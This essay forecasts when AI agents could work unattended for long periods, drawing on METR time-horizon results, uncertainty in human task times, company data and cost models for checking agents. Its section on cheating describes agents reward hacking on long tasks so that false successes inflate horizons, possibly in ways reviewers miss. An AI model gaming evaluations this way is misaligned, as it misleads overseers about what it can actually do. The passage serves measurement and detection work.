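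METR responded to this problem with the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

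These two figures fit METR's earlier results. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an estimate METR published in December 2025. Going from there to 40 hours takes about three doublings, and METR's update came 11 months later. Both news reports say the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but METR's March 2025 figure was seven months, so the pace has roughly doubled since then.

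### Work that needs judgment

The update's other new results are less impressive. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use. Its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have made some progress on these tasks too. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

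Training may explain the difference. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from their scores. This works best when a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Much of the work of running a shop is harder to check. For example, a program can't check whether the agent was right to give up on a supplier, though it can check whether the agent paid an invoice.

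### How wrong the human times could be

Every horizon depends on how long the tasks take people, and these times are uncertain. METR uses only successful attempts, which tends to make the times too short, because people who gave up would often have needed longer than those who finished. Hiring people who have never seen the task before biases the times upward, since someone who does similar work every day would probably be faster. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

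*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

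The doubling time is much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same. The error changes only the dates at which models reach a given horizon. METR calculated in 2025 that a tenfold error would shift those dates by about two years. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the same error would shift them by only one year.

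Errors that depend on a task's length are more serious because they change the trend itself. For example, METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, and found a doubling time of under three months. It suspects this differed from its original result partly because the human times for those repairs left out the time needed to get to know the program.

Suppose a newcomer needs 40 minutes for one repair and four hours for another, including half an hour each time to read the code. The second repair takes six times as long as the first. Without the reading time, the repairs take 10 minutes and 3.5 hours, so the second takes 21 times as long. If a series of models advanced from the first repair to the second, the same progress would count as 2.6 doublings of task length with the reading time included and 4.4 without it.

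ErnestScribbler describes a similar possible bias, which can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks are too short and the horizons have grown faster than they appear to. METR now has more long tasks, but their lengths are less certain. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are estimates, which may introduce a new bias. If the estimates for the longest tasks tend to be too high, recent growth will look faster than it was.

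Horizons were also easier to extend between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI systems as they get longer. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes within a year, so crossing this range may explain some of the apparent acceleration in that period. It can't explain the growth since then, because all the later horizons are longer than 30 minutes.

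### Cheating on the longest tasks

Reward hacking can also inflate an agent's horizon. This matters most on long tasks, where real successes are rare, so a few false ones can noticeably change the curve. In the worked example above, suppose half of the agent's successes on eight-hour tasks were cheats. Its true success rate on those tasks would be 10% instead of 20%, and its 50% horizon would be about 88 minutes instead of two hours.

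METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for runs in which a model cheated. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores before METR calculates a horizon. This removes the cheating they recognise, but a more capable model may still cheat in ways that reviewers miss. That would inflate the newest horizons more than the old ones and make the trend look steeper.

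### Clean tasks and messy work

The most common objection is that METR's tasks don't resemble real jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, a conclusion METR itself rejects. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score. It also found agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

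METR argues in its defence that the trend in horizons is more general than their level. In a follow-up study, it found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. An agent could then have a horizon of 40 hours in software and a few minutes in some other job.

Recent tests on real work support the objection about the level. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with horizons based on data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were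 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolated ones must be roughly nine and six hours.

This comparison is too harsh on METR. Naam estimated the longer horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, so they aren't METR's own measurements. The companies' staff also know their projects well, so a task that takes them 16 minutes might take one of METR's newcomers an hour or more. These differences could explain part of the gap, though probably not a factor of 33.

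The widening gap is a bigger challenge to METR's defence. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. One could divide METR's figures by a constant and keep the trend only if horizons on real work were shorter but doubled at the same pace. However, four months of data from one company are too little to establish a separate trend, especially as employees may give an agent harder work once it has handled the easy tasks.

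## Forecasting how long agents can be left to work alone

Before forecasting when an agent can run a shop for a month without supervision, the owner has to specify four things, each of which depends on a different measurement: the job, the failure rate they can tolerate, how often someone will check, and how much damage a failure does before someone notices it.

| Input | Example for the shop | Measurement that bears on it |
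|---|---|---|
| Job | A new stock system, or day-to-day management | Time horizon for a project with an end; hazard rate for a job that continues |
| Tolerated failure rate | One serious failure in 20 months of work | Survival curve, with enough runs to show a rate that low |
| Checking interval | Once a week | Hazard rate and time to recovery without help |
| Cost of an undetected failure | $100 a day | Damage left behind, and the delay before it becomes visible |

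### A project with an end

Suppose the new stock system would take a person a working month, or 167 hours. If an agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in

3.6 · log₂(167/40) ≈ 7.4 months

The agent would still fail at half of such projects, which few owners would accept. A 99% success rate takes much longer to reach, even for a project of one working week. If the hazard is constant, the agent needs a 50% horizon 69 times as long as the project, or about 2,760 hours. That takes 6.1 doublings, or 22 months. With a Weibull curve of shape 0.6, it needs a 50% horizon of about 46,000 hours (23 working years), which takes 10.2 doublings, or 37 months. A log-logistic curve equally steep at the 50% point gives 29 months.

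These forecasts assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, but it doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data, but he considers 99% horizons very uncertain.

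The starting values of 40 hours and 3.6 months are also METR's latest results in round numbers. The table repeats the calculation with older values to show how much such forecasts change. The second row uses the doubling time that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adopted in April 2026. He had previously assumed 5.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

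| Starting point | Doubling time | One month of work at 50% | One week at 99%, constant hazard | One week at 99%, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: 4 hours 50 minutes | 7 months | November 2028 | March 2031 | August 2033 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: 12 hours | 4 months | May 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026: about 40 hours | 3.6 months | July 2027 | September 2028 | December 2029 |

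The forecast date for a month of work is 16 months earlier in the last row than in the first, almost entirely because the doubling time is shorter. Starting from Opus 4.5 with a doubling time of 3.6 months would have given June 2027. An error in the latest horizon matters less. If the horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the possible error ErnestScribbler calculated, every date in the last row moves by about four months. The 99% date differs by 15 months depending on whether the forecast uses a constant hazard or the Weibull curve.

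### A job that continues

Managing the shop has no end, so the owner needs a different calculation. Suppose the agent makes 20 decisions a day, and 99.9% of them don't start a serious failure that the agent leaves unrepaired. If the decisions are independent, the chance of a month without an unrepaired failure is

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If an agent makes about 600 decisions a month and avoids starting such a failure in 99.99% of them, 94% of months would be free of these failures. To raise that to 99% of months, the agent could start one only about once in 60,000 decisions, or once in eight years.

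Showing that an agent is this reliable also takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of unrepaired failures is no higher than one in 10,000 decisions, a tester needs, by the rule of three, 30,000 decisions without such a failure, or 50 months of shop work. No published simulation comes close to that for a single model.

The two calculations can't replace each other, because a long horizon shows that an agent can solve hard problems, while most decisions in a shop are easy. At the pace of the original Vending-Bench's human player, a month of vending takes a little over two hours, far less than a 40-hour horizon. But the agent still has to make hundreds of decisions, and an order it forgets on day 5 can affect its work on day 25.

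The owner also cannot infer a long time horizon from a good record in the shop. An agent might order coffee correctly for years and still be unable to build the stock system. The time horizon depends only on the final result, so a project counts as a success even if the agent made serious mistakes and repaired them before the end. In a shop, customers may see such mistakes before the agent repairs them.

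### Comparing the forecasts with real work

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed, unaided, the work its researchers delegated to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results by task length.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
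| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A 40-hour horizon would imply a success rate of 86% to 95% on a three-hour task, depending on the curve used. The agents' actual success rate was about half that. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on work from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection.

Fitting a logistic curve to the two October figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, which is slower than METR's trend. Starting from 2.2 hours, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work in 22 months at METR's pace and 31 months at OpenAI's, compared with seven months in the first calculation.

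On the same curves, the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which matches the October figure Faisal reports. If the estimates are right, OpenAI's agents became much better at tasks they sometimes complete, but the length of task that someone could safely hand over barely changed. The 80% figures are rough because each curve has only two data points and the figures lie far outside the range of the data.

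OpenAI's task mix also changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. The change in tasks could also have hidden some progress if researchers began to delegate harder work. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model would separate these effects.

The type of work matters as much as its length. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model). A company should therefore forecast from results on its own kind of work.

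According to OpenAI's figures, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at the day's peak, on average, so much of this total comes from agents working in parallel. The total therefore doesn't measure how long any one agent worked without help.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

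The odds of success on the freelance projects rose about 27-fold in 13 months, which is good evidence of fast progress on real work. If the odds halve each time a task becomes twice as long, that equals nearly five doublings of the time horizon, or one every 2.7 months. Agents still fall below a professional's standard on more than half of the projects, and freelance projects end when the client receives the work.

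Even the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of general AI capability did not meet the employee standard in Hong's test on Epoch's own work. But a fixed standard can hide progress, because a model that improves from poor to nearly acceptable still fails.

### Expectations of faster progress

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has publicly revised her forecasts. In January, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, while the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20. By March, she expected more than 100 hours on software tasks like METR's.

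Her main reason was the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's longest tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it completed 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though these projects had unusually precise specifications.

By November, METR's estimate was about 40 hours, so the January forecast was too low. The March forecast now looks too high, but METR has not measured every model released this year, and its new tasks differ from the ones Cotra had in mind.

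Cotra also questions whether time horizons remain meaningful beyond a few weeks. A team can divide up a project that takes months, which it can't usefully do with a one-hour debugging job. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour pieces, a manager agent might be able to assign those pieces and keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months.

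An unattended project could last much longer than any agent's horizon if it is split into pieces and handed from one agent to the next. Its success would depend on the quality of the handovers, which the horizon doesn't measure. A tester could measure that quality by having a fresh agent continue from the written records after each piece and counting how often it contradicts earlier decisions.

Other forecasters expect progress to speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check that explanation.

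Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to work perhaps four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI doesn't increase at the same rate. New ideas become harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If better models keep accelerating the research that produces their successors, the doubling time will keep shrinking.

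Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They reach this milestone roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. Before METR's assessment, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

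Such a system would probably have to sustain long projects, but the forecast doesn't rest on measurements of unattended runs. The group has also become less confident in time horizons and now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

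If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, agents would be able to do a month of work at 50% success within four months, and a week of work at 99% success within 11 to 18 months. METR's published horizons don't yet show this speedup, since they grew at roughly the same pace in 2026 as in 2024 and 2025. The case for compounding acceleration will be weaker if the next few updates show the same pace on comparable tasks, but if the doubling time falls to two months, the forecasts above will be too slow.

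METR is more cautious about long projects in its evaluations of individual models. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. By September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

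### The half-life tax

A more sceptical view is that errors will keep long unattended runs uneconomical even if agents can sometimes complete them. An agent with success rate *S* needs 1/*S* attempts on average to complete a task, and the failed attempts add to the cost. This extra cost, also called the half-life tax, rises faster than the length of the task because longer attempts cost more and fail more often.

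Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. For each hour a task would take a person, an attempt by the agent costs $10 in computing and $20 for a reviewer to spend 12 minutes checking it. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a Weibull shape of 0.6.

| Task length | Average attempts | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.3 | $310 | $800 |
| 40 hours | 2 | $2,400 | $4,000 |
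| 167 hours | 5.1 | $25,700 | $16,700 |

Each attempt costs 30% of what the person would cost, so the agent is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than 30% of the time. In this example, it does so up to about 100 hours. Either free computing or halving the review time would raise that limit to about 163 hours, and doubling the horizon would raise it to 200.

Two thirds of the cost of each attempt is human review, which doesn't get cheaper as computers improve. In practice, review can also be harder than in the example. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

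The table's estimates are based on independent retries, which is too optimistic because agents fail some tasks on every attempt. They also leave out any review before the end, which makes them too pessimistic about long projects. If a reviewer checks the 167-hour project after every eight hours of work and the agent repeats only the failed pieces, the cost falls from $25,700 to about $6,500. The reviewer must be able to judge each piece separately, which is easier for a database than for a marketing plan.

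The half-life tax is therefore a better reason to check agents often than to keep them off long projects. It also partly explains why the two mathematical proofs succeeded, since a program checked every step with almost no human effort.

Another sceptical argument is that agents can't become more reliable as a job goes on, because nothing they experience changes the model. A person usually understands a project better in its second week than in its first, but an agent's knowledge of the project has to fit in its context window or its notes. This is a real weakness, yet the time horizons METR measures have kept doubling without any change in how agents learn on the job. Agents that make fewer errors at each step can run for longer, even if errors still compound.

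Naam's argument is stronger when he points to the gap between METR's results and companies' internal data. The 33-fold gap with OpenAI's internal horizon is about five doublings. If the gap stays the same size, real work lags METR's trend by about 18 months, but if it keeps growing, METR's trend will be a poor guide to when companies can leave agents to work alone.

Sceptics should change their minds if internal success rates on a fixed set of tasks rise as quickly as METR's trend implies, or if reviewers need much less time for each piece of work they accept. Long runs that were registered in advance and had no human help or serious failures would be stronger evidence. Those who extrapolate the trend would have to change their minds if the 50% horizon grew for several more years and the internal 80% horizon was still below an hour.

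### How often to check

For the shop, the owner can compare the cost of checking with the cost of leaving a failure undetected. Let a check cost *K*, let *h* be the daily hazard and let a failure cost *L* for each day until someone finds it. If the owner checks every *c* days, a failure lasts about *c*/2 days on average, so the expected daily cost is

*K*/*c* + *hLc*/2

This is lowest when

*c* = √(2*K* / (*hL*))

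At 99.9% reliability per decision, the shop agent starts an unrepaired failure on about 2% of days. If a check costs $50 and a failure costs $100 a day, the owner should check every seven days. At 99.99% reliability, the agent starts such a failure on 0.2% of days, and the best interval is 22 days. An agent that fails a tenth as often can run only about three times as long between checks.

The best interval between checks grows with the square root of the time between failures, so forecasts of how long agents can work unattended should rise more slowly than the time between failures. If the time between failures doubled every 3.6 months, the best interval would double only every 7.2 months. If checks took less effort, it would be worthwhile to check more often, which would shorten unattended runs when a person does the checking. Runs could get longer if a program did the checking, because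 no person would have to be there.

The formula doesn't cover damage that happens all at once, such as an agent emptying the shop's bank account. A weekly check would find the loss but not prevent it. The agent can instead ask for approval before taking such actions. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. If the shop's agent had to ask before making any payment above $1,000, the owner might leave it alone for weeks of routine orders.
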